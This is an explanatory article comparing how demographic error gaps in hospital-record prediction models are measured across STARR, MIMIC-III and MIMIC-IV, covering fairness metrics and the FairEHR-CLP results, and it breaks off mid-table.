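# Demographic gaps in prediction models built on hospital records, and how they differ between STARR, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

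## Hospital records, risk models and the three datasets

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file on a patient, containing demographics, vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, treatments and notes. Researchers train models on many of these records to estimate a patient's risk of events such as death during the stay, delirium after surgery or readmission within 30 days. These estimates could help staff decide whom to watch more closely. But all of these models make mistakes, and the mistakes often affect some groups of patients more than others.

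Researchers compare prediction errors between groups of patients defined by sensitive attributes, such as race, ethnicity, gender, age and socioeconomic status. Much of the evidence comes from three collections of records: STARR, from Stanford University's hospitals in California, and MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, both from one hospital in Boston. This research tries to determine which attribute has the largest error gaps and why the answer can change from one collection to another.

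### A model that predicts death in intensive care

In *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) built a risk model for intensive care units (ICUs), the wards for a hospital's sickest patients. The model uses data from the first 48 hours of a stay to estimate the chance that the patient will die before leaving the hospital. The researchers trained it on MIMIC-III and released the code, and several dozen other teams later used the same setup. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) rebuilt the model and examined its errors.

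For every 1,000 Boston stays in the test data, their results work out to roughly 116 deaths. The model flags about 48 patients as likely to die, and 30 of them do, so it misses 86 of the 116 deaths. Its accuracy is 89.6%, only slightly above the 88.4% that would come from predicting survival for every patient.

The model also worked less well for some patients than for others. Among other measures, Röösli and colleagues compared groups by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives (0.5 is guessing). Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had a clearly lower AUROC than patients with private insurance, although death was about equally common in the two groups (8.5% and 8.3%). Black patients had a lower AUROC than White patients, both in Boston and when the team ran the model on Stanford's records.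 AUROC also equals the share of deaths a model catches, averaged over all possible false alarm rates, so on that average the model misses more deaths among Black patients.

The gaps appeared even though the model's 17 inputs do not include race or insurance. The size of the gaps is less certain because, by the published counts, the whole Stanford cohort contains only about 33 deaths among Black patients, and a few more or fewer would shift the estimate.

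*A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* describes a model for 28,460 MIMIC-III patients, 82% of them White. Its developers altered the training data so that the model would miss deaths at statistically equivalent rates in White and non-White patients. The model's overall AUROC was 0.78. The study combined Black, Asian and all other non-White patients into a single group, so it could not detect gaps between them.

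### From a record to a prediction

Turning the raw record into an alarm involves several seemingly routine technical choices, and each can change which patients the model works well for.

A study's cohort is the set of patients it covers. Harutyunyan and colleagues started from 42,276 adult ICU stays. For the death model they kept only stays of more than 48 hours, and Röösli and colleagues ended up with about 21,000 when they repeated the selection. The model and its reported errors therefore exclude patients who died or left intensive care within two days. In *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) predicted the same outcome on MIMIC-IV, but included only patients aged 15 or over and only their first ICU stay, if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. After dropping stays with less than 24 hours of records, they had 43,005.

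The time window determines which part of the stay goes into the model. Meng and colleagues used 24 hours, while the Boston benchmark used 48. A window that runs too close to the event makes prediction artificially easy, because a dying patient's measurements already indicate the outcome. Some researchers therefore discard the last six hours before a death. Meng and colleagues considered this unnecessary because 96% of the patients who died had more than 30 hours of measurements before death.

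Harutyunyan and colleagues used 17 input variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose and the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of consciousness. Meng and colleagues used 164, including demographic details and 33 markers for other illnesses. *FairEHR-CLP* (Wang, Pillai and colleagues, 2024), which tested the same methods on STARR, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, also used the text of clinical notes, with demographic terms removed.

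No patient has a complete record, and most models need a value for every variable. In the MIMIC-III cohort, 81% of stays have no height in the first 48 hours, and about 70% have no record of the oxygen concentration the patient was breathing. Harutyunyan and colleagues replaced missing values with "normal" ones, such as 170 cm for height, 21% for oxygen (ordinary air) and the full score of 15 for consciousness. A patient who was never measured therefore appears healthy on that variable. Meng and colleagues instead copied the nearest earlier or later reading, and used the average of the training patients when a variable was missing altogether. Wang and colleagues used multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which estimates each missing value from the patient's other variables. A group with sparser records will have more filled-in values under any of these methods.

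The outcome label, which the model learns to predict, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For death in the hospital, Meng and colleagues checked whether the admission record held a time of death. This is among the most reliable labels, though a patient who dies at home the day after discharge counts as a survivor. Delirium is a less reliable label because somebody has to notice and record it.

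The benchmark model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the hours in order and keeps a running summary. During training, it predicts a risk for each patient, and an algorithm compares that risk with the label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total error. Each stay normally adds one term to that total. Black patients account for 9.5% of the Boston stays, so about nine-tenths of the terms come from other patients.

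A model has to be tested on patients who were not in its training data, because a flexible model can memorize its training cases. Meng and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of their stays to training, 20% to a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and 20% to the final test. They kept one stay per patient, so no patient appeared in more than one set. External validation is a harder check that tests the model on patients from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Röösli and colleagues did this by testing the Boston model on Stanford patients.

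The model raises an alarm when a patient's predicted risk exceeds a chosen threshold, which the benchmark set at 0.5. Where only about one patient in eight dies, few patients reach a predicted risk of 50%, which helps explain why the model missed three deaths in four. A lower threshold would catch more deaths but also raise more false alarms. How fair a model appears also depends on the measure used. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman and Hashem (2026) studied ICU death prediction on MIMIC-IV and found that the same fairness intervention could look quite different when judged by AUROC, by the share of deaths caught or by the rate of false alarms.

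### STARR, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

The figures in the table come from Stanford Medicine, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). The starting year for STARR comes from Stanford's documentation.

| | STARR | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Stanford's adult and children's hospitals, a third hospital (Tri-Valley) and affiliated clinics | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston |
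| Years | 2000 onward, still growing | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 |
| Patients | More than 4.3 million | More than 40,000 | 364,627, of whom 65,366 had an ICU stay |
| Care covered | All hospital and clinic care | Intensive care | Intensive care and the emergency department |

STARR (the Stanford Medicine Research Data Repository) is a store of records from which researchers extract their own datasets. Weber, Pallas and colleagues (2024), in *Compliant Self Service Access to Secondary Use Clinical Data at Stanford Medicine*, trace it to a project that began in 2003 and went live in 2008 under another name. Since 2015 it has drawn data nightly from the record software of both main hospitals, made by the US company Epic. Descriptions of its coverage vary. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (2024) gives 2008 as the first year of STARR-OMOP, the version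 that Stanford has converted to a table layout common to many hospitals. For fairness research, which patients researchers select matters more than the start date, and two papers that both call their data STARR describe very different people. Röösli and colleagues used 6,407 ICU stays from November 2014 to July 2019, while Wang and colleagues used 46,933 cases from surgical patients aged 50 or over.

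STARR's data are also incomplete. Its *Electronic Health Record* page estimates that about a quarter of patients have records from other hospital systems, which the research versions leave out. A patient who goes home from Stanford and goes to a different hospital two weeks later may appear not to have needed further hospital care.

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs the project with the Boston hospital. MIMIC-III is finished, and its last version dates from 2016. MIMIC-IV is still changing, so two papers may disagree because they used different versions. Its records ended in 2019 until version 3.0, released in July 2024, added 2020 to 2022, the years of the COVID-19 pandemic. That version raised the number of ICU stays from 73,181 to 94,458. Version 3.1, released in October 2024, fixed small errors. Of the patients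 in the table, 141,175 visited only the emergency department, so a study of intensive care uses a fairly small part of the dataset.

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and share the patients admitted from 2008 to 2012. Location therefore cannot explain a difference in a model's error gaps between them. The possible explanations are the period, the rules for selecting patients, the way staff and software recorded the data, and chance. Recording changed in 2008, when the hospital's ICUs switched their bedside information system from Philips CareVue to iMDsoft MetaVision.

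Some patients appear in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may be tested on patients from its training data. Outside researchers cannot identify and remove these patients, because MIMIC-IV uses new patient identifiers and shifts the dates differently. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022) keeps only the MIMIC-III stays from the CareVue years, 2001 to 2008, and excludes 6,636 people who also had a hospitalization in MIMIC-IV. Wang and colleagues used this subset, so their MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV patients do not overlap.

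Removing patients who returned in later years biases the CareVue subset, as Johnson and colleagues point out. Someone treated in 2005 who came back in 2010 must have survived the first stay, so the removal excludes only survivors and makes deaths more common in the subset than they were among all the patients treated. It also leaves fewer patients with chronic illnesses who kept returning to the same hospital. Results on the CareVue subset are therefore not fully comparable to results on MIMIC-III.

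### Who can use the data

Researchers anywhere can get free access to the two Boston datasets, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, through the platform PhysioNet. Applicants take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement that, among other things, forbids attempts to identify patients. Approval for MIMIC-III takes at least a week. PhysioNet also offers a sample of 100 MIMIC-III patients that requires no credentials.

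Stanford's rules are tighter. Researchers need approval from both the ethics board and the university's privacy office, according to Stanford Medicine's *Data Inventories* page. However, any Stanford researcher can use a copy without identifying details before ethics approval, according to the *Collaborator Spotlight* from OHDSI, the research network that maintains the common table layout. Outsiders need a formal collaboration unless they use the smaller curated extracts that Stanford shares.

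This difference in access explains much of MIMIC's dominance. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that progress in medical machine learning was hard to measure because each team used its own private data and defined the task in its own way, and they offered their MIMIC-III benchmark as a common standard. Röösli and colleagues estimated that MIMIC has led to thousands of AI models. A large literature therefore rests on the patients and practices of one teaching hospital. Anyone with MIMIC credentials and the code can rerun the Boston half of a Stanford–Boston comparison, while checking the Stanford half depends largely on Stanford's own researchers.

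### The five attributes as the records hold them

In the MIMIC-III and STARR cohorts of Röösli and colleagues, gender has only two categories, female and male, and no missing entries.

US institutions commonly treat race (White, Black, Asian and so on) and ethnicity (Hispanic or Latino, or not) as separate categories. Wang and colleagues do the same and compare errors on each. Röösli and colleagues combine the two into one list of five groups, which they call ethnicity. They count Black Hispanic patients as Black, Asian Hispanic patients as Asian, and White Hispanic patients as Hispanic, so their "White" group includes only non-Hispanic White patients. Gaps reported for Hispanic patients in two studies can therefore refer to different sets of people.

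US privacy rules treat very high ages as identifying, and each dataset hides them differently. MIMIC-III shifts the birth dates of patients over 89, so they appear to be more than 300 years old. MIMIC-IV gives all of them the age of 91. The de-identified copy of STARR removes all of a patient's events once the patient turns 90, according to Stanford's *STARR-OMOP Documentation* (2025). The oldest patients are also at the greatest risk of death. In the MIMIC-III cohort of Röösli and colleagues, 21.8% of stays by people aged 90 and over ended in death, compared with 5.6% at ages 18 to 29. Most studies group patients into age bands, and Wang and colleagues use ten-year bands.

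Researchers use type of health insurance as a substitute for socioeconomic status. Medicare is the federal program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, covers people with low incomes under rules that vary by state. Most other people have private insurance, usually through an employer, and some have none. Röösli and colleagues use four categories: Medicare, Medicaid, private and other. MIMIC-IV has had six since version 3.0, with separate categories for patients who pay for themselves and those the hospital does not charge.

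Medicaid coverage is a reasonable sign of low income, but Medicare coverage mostly reflects age. Medicare is the largest insurance category in both the MIMIC-III cohort (57% of patients) and the STARR cohort (52%). A gap between Medicare and privately insured patients is therefore largely a gap between older and younger patients, even when a paper classifies it as socioeconomic.

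## How a gap between patient groups is measured

Most measures of a gap start from four counts. Once the outcomes are known, every patient is a true positive (the model raised an alarm and the event happened), a false negative (an event but no alarm), a false positive (an alarm but no event) or a true negative (neither). Researchers count these separately for each subgroup and compare the results.

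Suppose a model covers two groups of 1,000 patients each. The event it predicts happens to 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the patients who have the event and 10% of those who do not.

| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | | 120 | 60 |
| False negatives (FN) | | 80 | 40 |
| False positives (FP) | | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives (TN) | | 720 | 810 |
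| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of patients flagged | (TP + FP) / all patients | 20% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 40% |
| Error rate | (FP + FN) / all patients | 16% | 13% |

Whether this model counts as fair depends on which row a researcher compares. The common criteria, with Y for the event, Ŷ for the alarm and G for the group, are:

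- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). The model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). The TPR is the same.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, and also Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b). Both the TPR and the FPR are the same.

The model in the table meets equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by five percentage points. Its alarms are correct 60% of the time in group A and 40% of the time in group B.

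Demographic parity, unlike the other criteria, ignores the outcome and compares only the share of patients flagged in each group. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B have the outcome, a perfect model would flag those shares and so fail the criterion. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) recommends measures of this kind mainly where the recorded outcomes may reflect unequal care. Of the 63 fairness metrics it found in the literature, only 19 were designed for health care.

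The name of a fairness metric doesn't always match what a study computed. The "demographic parity ratio" in *Fair Patient Model* (2023) compares overall error rates rather than the share of patients flagged. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "Equalized Opportunity" for a figure that combines gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

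### Measures that do not need a threshold

Every rate in the table changes if the hospital moves the alarm threshold. AUROC, AUPRC and calibration use the predicted risks directly.

AUROC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who has the event than for a random patient who doesn't. To measure a gap, researchers calculate AUROC separately within two subgroups and subtract one from the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so if a model halved every predicted risk for Black patients, their AUROC would stay the same, but many more of them would fall below the alarm threshold. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-group version that would detect this change. It measures the probability that a patient with the event from one group has a higher predicted risk than a patient without it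 from another. This version matters most when patients from different groups compete for the same beds.

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision (PPV) against recall (TPR) as the threshold moves. A model that guesses has a precision equal to the outcome frequency, so its AUPRC would be about 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B. A raw AUPRC gap therefore depends on both the quality of the model and how common the outcome is in each group. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that choosing models by AUPRC favors the subgroup with more events when outcome frequencies differ enough, and advises against using AUPRC where fairness between groups matters.

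Calibration means that predicted risks match what happens: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event. For every risk level r and every group, Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = r. Researchers usually sort a group's patients into bins by predicted risk and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of the group's patients in the bin) × |observed event rate in the bin − mean predicted risk in the bin|

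*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a fairness audit tested on synthetic patients, computes calibration error with two kinds of bins because the choice of bins can bias the result. It also reports the error in the worst bin, since an average can hide a badly wrong estimate for the few patients at highest risk.

Few studies check calibration by group. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a review of models built on health records, covers 12 studies that used fairness metrics. Nine compared error rates and one compared calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) reviews a wider literature, in which 184 papers used performance-based metrics and only nine considered calibration. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers 45 high-impact papers on heart disease and COVID-19 models, none of which included a fairness metric.

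### One number for many subgroups

With two subgroups, a gap is a simple subtraction. Five racial categories make ten pairs, and researchers have to decide how to combine them.

Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of STARR, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, average over all pairs. For K subgroups they compute:

EO(TPR) = average of |TPRᵢ − TPRⱼ| over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs

EO(FPR) = average of |FPRᵢ − FPRⱼ| over the same pairs

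EO = (EO(TPR) + EO(FPR)) / 2

Other audits take the largest difference. The definition in *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, is:

EO(max) = the larger of (highest TPR − lowest TPR) and (highest FPR − lowest FPR)

The two versions can give very different results. Imagine five subgroups with the same FPR, where the TPR is 60% in four of them and 40% in the fifth. The maximum version gives 20 percentage points. In the pairwise version, four of the ten pairs differ by 20 points, so the average TPR gap is 8 points, and averaging this with the FPR gap of zero gives an EO of 4 points. Merging the four subgroups with a 60% TPR into one would raise the pairwise EO to 10 points without changing any patient's prediction.

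The pairwise average therefore tends to understate a gap that affects one group out of many. The maximum has the opposite weakness because it depends entirely on the most extreme groups, which are often the smallest and so the most affected by chance. For the TPR, Roy and colleagues point out that the number of patients with the event in the smaller group limits precision, and that number can be tiny even in a large dataset.

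### EDDI and its sign problem

Wang and colleagues also introduced a metric of their own, the Error Distribution Disparity Index (EDDI), because they thought EO oversimplified comparisons between groups of very different sizes. It compares each subgroup's error rate, eₖ, with the overall error rate, e:

EDDI = (1/K) × Σ (eₖ − e) / max(e, 1 − e)

In the example, the model makes 290 errors among 2,000 patients, so e is 14.5%. Group A's error rate of 16% is 1.5 points above that, and group B's 13% is 1.5 points below. Dividing these deviations by 85.5%, the larger of e and 1 − e, gives +1.75% and −1.75%. With absolute values, EDDI would be about 1.8%. The formula as printed has none, so the two deviations cancel and EDDI is zero. EO is also zero, so neither metric reflects the difference in error rates.

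When the subgroups are equal in size, the signed EDDI is zero however wide the gap. Averaging the signed deviations is the same as subtracting the overall error rate from the plain average of the subgroup error rates, and with equal groups those two rates are identical. With unequal groups, the signed EDDI is positive if the smaller groups have higher error rates. For example, if 900 patients have an error rate of 10% and 100 patients have one of 20%, the signed EDDI is 4.5% and the absolute version is 5.6%.

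This could distort a comparison between attributes. Gender usually splits patients into two groups of fairly similar size, so a signed EDDI would be small for gender almost regardless of the model's errors. It would shrink less for race, which has one large group and several small ones. Every EDDI value that Wang and colleagues report for their models is positive. Absolute values would guarantee that, but signed values could also be positive if small groups had more errors, so it is unclear from the published numbers which version their code used.

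The team posted its paper in February 2024 and last revised it that August. Hooman and colleagues, writing in 2025, reproduce the formula with its signs and warn that adding positive and negative values can misrepresent the result. They square the deviations instead. With dₖ for a subgroup's scaled deviation, their version is:

EDDI(FAME) = (1/K) × √(Σ dₖ²)

Squaring solves the sign problem, but EDDI still has a smaller one. It shrinks as the number of subgroups grows, even if the typical deviation stays the same. Hooman and colleagues' abstract describes the method as based on the root mean square, which would divide by K inside the square root. Their formula divides by K outside it, so the result is the root mean square divided by √K. In the example, the formula gives 1.24%, while a true root mean square would give 1.75%. Hooman and colleagues use four age bands and five types of insurance,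 so EDDI would be about a tenth lower for insurance than for age if the typical deviations were the same size. Their EDDI values are also on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues.

Even with absolute values, EDDI is hard to interpret without each group's outcome frequency, because the overall error rate combines missed events with false alarms and depends heavily on how common the event is. If a model flagged nobody, the TPR and FPR would be zero in both groups and EO would show no gap. The error rates, however, would equal the event rates, 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and the absolute EDDI would be 5.9%. A large EDDI can therefore mean simply that one group has more events.

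### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In the example, the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, but an alarm is less reliable in group B. This follows from how the quantities relate to each other. If p is a group's outcome frequency, then:

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If the TPR and FPR are fixed, the PPV must change when p changes. This conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists showed that its error rates differed between Black and White defendants, and its developers replied that it was equally well calibrated for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan then proved that a model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration when outcome rates differ between groups.

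*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives an example of two patient groups with outcome rates of 20% and 30%. A test that catches 80% of events and correctly clears 80% of other patients has a PPV of 50% in the first group and about 63% in the second. For a high-risk or low-risk result to correspond to the same risk in both groups, the test would need an FPR of about 39% in the second group, compared with 20% in the first.

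There is a short proof for predicted risks as well. Let s₁ be the average predicted risk of a group's patients who have the event, and s₀ the average for those who do not. If the model is calibrated, the group's average predicted risk equals its outcome frequency:

p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p

Rearranging gives s₀ / (1 − s₁) = p / (1 − p). Two groups with the same s₁ and s₀ must therefore have the same p, unless the model is perfect, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that a calibrated model can match groups on one type of error, but that it then does no better than a model that replaces some patients' predictions with random ones.

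The conflict also appears in practice. In a large study of clinical models, Pfohl (2020) found that penalizing differences between groups during training made the models less accurate and introduced differences in calibration.

This matters more when outcome rates differ more between groups. In the Boston cohort of Röösli and colleagues, Medicaid and privately insured patients died at almost the same rate, so a model could come close to meeting both criteria. Death rates differed almost fourfold between the oldest and youngest patients, so a model could not meet both criteria for those groups.

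### Which error matters for which decision

Since no model can satisfy every criterion, someone has to choose among them, and *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls this "a policy choice". The right choice depends on what staff do with the prediction. Roy and colleagues discuss this choice for readmission, sepsis and death in the hospital.

A high predicted risk of readmission triggers extra support, such as home nursing visits, help with medication or an early appointment. If the model misses a patient who will be readmitted, that patient goes home without this support, while a false alarm uses some staff time. Roy and colleagues therefore prioritize the gap between groups in the share of cases missed, which is the same size as the gap in true positive rate (TPR). *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity* (2023), a study of diabetes prediction, uses the same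 measure because diabetes is preventable.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that in septic shock, average survival falls by about 7.6% with each hour's delay in effective antibiotics, so missed cases again matter most. But a model can catch more cases by raising more alarms, and staff who hear too many may start to ignore them. It is therefore useful to compare each group's TPR at a fixed alarm rate.

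If a model that predicts death misses a deteriorating patient, doctors may move that patient to closer care too late. If it wrongly predicts death, they may talk to the family too early about limiting treatment. Roy and colleagues note that the intensity of end-of-life treatment already differs by race, so a gap in the false positive rate could worsen that disparity. Calibration also matters, because doctors may use the predicted risk itself when they talk to families.

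Paulus and Kent distinguish between two uses of a prediction model. When a doctor and a patient are deciding whether a treatment is worth its side effects, both want the most accurate estimate possible, and Paulus and Kent argue that an unbiased model is enough. When a hospital uses predictions to ration something scarce, such as organs or intensive care beds, patients have competing interests, and equal treatment of groups becomes a separate question. A mortality model could serve both purposes in the same ward, so it may need a different test for each.

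Net benefit combines both types of error into one figure based on the decision. If staff act on risks above a threshold t, then:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. A threshold of 20% implies that staff would accept four false alarms to catch one more event. At that threshold, the example model's net benefit is 0.10 in group A and about 0.04 in group B, even though the TPR and FPR are identical. The group with more events has more to gain. In THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction*, Cambridge researchers apply this to a diabetes prevention program and to lung cancer screening. They treat a larger benefit for a group in worse health as a step toward equity, where a strict comparison of the groups would count it as a gap. Matos and colleagues found no other fairness metric that measures clinical usefulness.

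Equalizing predictions may also bring patients little benefit. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. It recommends collecting urine with a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. A 2022 version no longer used race, and its true positive rate was more equal between Black children and others. With this version, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

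The team then estimated the value of each child's expected outcome, using the costs of tests and treatment, and concluded that the new version had not made these outcomes more equal. The estimated gap did fall by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale where the average child scored 0.95, but the change was not statistically significant. The study had so few children that it could easily have missed a real improvement.

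### Whether equal performance is the right target

All these comparisons assume that a fair model would perform equally well in every group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. The best possible model would give each patient's true probability of the event based on the available data. They show that even this model, with unlimited and representative data, would not generally have the same TPR and FPR in every group, because patients differ between groups.

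Suppose most young ICU patients have a risk of death near 1% and a few have a risk near 90%, while most old patients fall between 20% and 50%. A perfect estimate of risk would separate patients who die from those who survive well among the young and poorly among the old. The AUROC gap would be large, and no better model built from the same data could close it.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check how much of a gap comes from differences between patients. They reweight the whole population so that its mix of patient characteristics matches the subgroup's, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population and on the subgroup. If the two match, the mix of patients explains the gap. They tried this on US census data. Differences in the data explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income above $50,000, but generally did not explain the gap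 in predicting enrollment in public health insurance. For that second task, giving the model race and ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group.

The check can also make a poor model look acceptable, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model assesses patients with kidney failure poorly, and kidney failure is more common among Black patients. After reweighting, the model does equally badly on both sides of the comparison, so the gap seems to be explained, even though a better model might have narrowed it.

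Matos and colleagues report a related debate over whether developers should aim for equal performance across groups or a minimum standard for every group. An advantage of a minimum standard is that a developer cannot meet it by making the model worse for the patients it currently serves best. However, someone must decide what level is good enough, and that level would differ between a sepsis alarm and a readmission score.

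Pfohl and colleagues also assume that the data represent the patients of interest and that the recorded outcomes are correct. Hospital records often meet neither condition. Because STARR leaves out readmissions to other hospital systems, a model can have the same measured TPR in every group and still miss more real readmissions in the groups that are more often readmitted elsewhere.

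## Five attributes compared on STARR, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

The most direct evidence on how error gaps differ between the three datasets comes from FairEHR-CLP, in which Wang and colleagues trained one kind of model on all of them and compared its errors by gender, race, ethnicity, age and socioeconomic status. Gender had the smallest gap on every dataset. Race had the largest gap on STARR and MIMIC-III, while age had the largest on MIMIC-IV, slightly larger than race. Overall, MIMIC-III had the largest gaps of the three datasets on one of the study's two measures and the smallest on the other.

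### How the study worked

The team chose surgical patients aged 50 or over, whom it considered especially exposed to bias because of age-related problems such as impaired cognition. The model had three tasks, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- delirium, a state of confusion and poor attention that becomes more common with age
- opioid use disorder, the harmful use of opioid drugs, which doctors often prescribe for pain
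- readmission to a hospital within 30 days of discharge

For each task, the model used vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes from the 24 hours after the operation, along with the patient's demographic details. It used all five sensitive attributes to make predictions, whereas the benchmark model for ICU deaths had no access to race or insurance.

The opioid task differs from the other two because it is closer to recognizing a diagnosis than to forecasting an event. Many patients with opioid use disorder had it before surgery, and their notes may mention it, whereas readmission happens after the model makes its prediction.

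The team randomly assigned 80% of each dataset to training and 20% to testing, and reported averages and standard deviations over five runs. The training data included synthetic patients, but Wang and colleagues' published code tests the model only on real ones. The team tried many combinations of settings, but the February 2024 preprint, the source of the figures here, describes no separate validation set for choosing among them. If the team picked the settings that did best on the test patients, the reported gaps are somewhat too small. The preprint also gives no alarm threshold, but a classifier of this type normally picks the more likely of the two answers, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.

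### Three very different cohorts

| | STARR | MIMIC-III (CareVue subset) | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 46,933 | 4,302 | 15,918 |
| Delirium | 7,417 (15.8%) | 272 (6.3%) | 7,962 (50.0%) |
| Opioid use disorder | 4,777 (10.2%) | 304 (7.1%) | 1,749 (11.0%) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12,014 (25.6%) | 328 (7.6%) | 6,782 (42.6%) |

The STARR data covered surgical patients generally, including people who recover on a normal ward. According to Wang and colleagues, the MIMIC datasets have no explicit code for surgical patients, so the team used patients from the surgical ICU. These patients are sicker on the whole, and some may not have had an operation.

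MIMIC-IV has a higher rate of delirium than STARR, as expected for sicker patients, but MIMIC-III has less than half STARR's rate even though its patients are also sicker. The two Boston cohorts come from the same hospital and the same type of ward, but MIMIC-IV's rate is almost eight times MIMIC-III's. The patients are unlikely to have changed that much between the 2000s and the 2010s. More likely, staff looked for delirium more often in the later period or recorded it differently. Rates elsewhere vary just as widely. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postoperative delirium in non-cardiac surgery* covers 203,374 operations at Samsung Medical Center in South Korea, where only 1.4% of patients had a delirium diagnosis.

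The readmission rates also differ widely, at 8% and 43%. Part of the reason may be that the CareVue subset leaves out anyone who came back to the hospital in the MIMIC-IV years. People who return often are more likely to return within a month, so removing them would lower the readmission rate. This is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The models also had different inputs. The Boston and Stanford lists of vital signs and laboratory tests each contain 27 variables, but they share only about 18. The Boston list includes arterial blood measurements, such as oxygen pressure and acidity, which staff take mainly from seriously ill patients. The Stanford list instead has a liver enzyme, albumin and several measures of red blood cells. The published code for STARR also loads the type of surgery and whether the patient uses tobacco. The type of surgery would be hard to supply for a Boston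 cohort that the team assembled without surgery codes.

### The gaps by attribute

The table gives the pairwise-average EO and the EDDI for each attribute, averaged over the three tasks. Lower values are better for both, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

| Attribute | STARR: EO (%) | STARR: EDDI (%) | MIMIC-III: EO (%) | MIMIC-III: EDDI (%) | MIMIC-IV: EO (%) | MIMIC-IV: EDDI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
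| Gender | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 3.3 ± 0.4 |
| Race | 5.2 ± 0.8 | 4.7 ± 0.7 | 5.9 ± 0.6 | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 3.8 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 0.7 |
| Ethnicity | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 0.6 |
| Age | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 3.7 ± 0.4 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 4.1 ± 0.8 | 4.4 ± 0.8 |
| Socioeconomic status (insurance) | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 3.1 ± 0.6 | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 3.7 ± 0.5 |

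On STARR and MIMIC-III, race has the largest gap by either measure, followed by age, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and gender. On MIMIC-IV, age comes first and race second, and the rest of the order is the same. The preprint's summary describes race as the most biased attribute without noting this exception.

The swap is too small to mean much. The figures below are the race gap minus the age gap, in percentage points. The ± figures are the standard deviation of the difference, which is √(a² + b²) for two independent results with standard deviations a and b.

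| Race gap minus age gap | EO | EDDI |
|---|---|---|
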